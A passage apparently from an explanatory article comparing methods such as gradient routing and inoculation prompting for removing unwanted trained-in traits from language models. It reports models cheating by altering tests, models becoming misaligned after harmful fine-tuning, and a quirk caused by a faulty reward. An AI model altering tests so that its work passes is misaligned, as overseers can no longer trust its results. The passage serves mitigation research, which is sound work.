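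Gradient routing has therefore removed behavioural tendencies as well as knowledge, at least for cheating and a few artificial habits. Cheating on tests is broader than a fact but much narrower than flattery, and a monitor can recognise an altered test more easily than an insincere compliment. The experiments measured how often the models cheated but did not measure how quickly further training would bring the cheating back.

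### What each method requires

| Method | What the developer must know beforehand | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Which directions to remove | Finding and interpreting the directions |
| BLOCK-EM | Which features produce the trait | A first training run that produces the trait, a sparse autoencoder, and a second copy of the model during training |
| Inoculation prompting | How to describe the trait in words | Almost no computation, but a lot of testing of prompts |
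| Gradient routing | How to recognise some examples of the trait | Extra weights, extra training, and sometimes worse performance on the task |

All four require the developer to know about the trait before the training that would produce it. Improving a model's general character earlier does not seem to be a substitute. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different data. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets.

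OpenAI noticed the goblins only after GPT-5.1 was in use, too late for any of these methods to help that model. For a later model, gradient routing would be a natural choice, because a list of creature words could flag many relevant answers and absorption might cover some creatures not on the list. Removing the faulty reward, as OpenAI did, is much simpler. The more elaborate methods are worth the extra work mainly when the same examples also teach something the developer wants to keep, as the Nerdy answers might have taught playfulness.
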